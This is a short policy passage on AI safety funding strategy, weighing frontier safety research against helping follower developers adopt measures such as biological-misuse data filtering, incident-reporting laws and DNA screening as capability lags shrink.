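Whether frontier work or wider adoption should come first depends on whether a usable method already exists. For loss of control, developers have no accepted way to show that a highly capable model is safe, so those behind the frontier have little to adopt yet. The next skilled researcher will probably achieve more by working on frontier models, either inside a company or with an evaluator that has real access. For biological misuse, filtering already works on small models and costs little. Testing it on larger models and persuading open-weight developers to use it shouldn't wait for another breakthrough.

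Some field-wide work should also start early because it is slow. If it takes two years to build a working relationship with a Chinese developer or pass a law on incident reporting, someone has to begin well before the method they hope to spread is ready. This work needs different skills from alignment research, so it would take few people away from safety work at frontier developers. The benefits of the two kinds of work could then add together, as those of the two strategies did in Kypridemos and colleagues' model of heart disease.

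A shorter capability lag would strengthen the case for moving money to followers sooner. If the lag fell to one month, a method that took three months to adopt would have to be ready two months before the frontier reached the capability for followers to have it in place in time. Funders would then do better to pay for measures that followers can adopt in advance, and for defences such as DNA screening.
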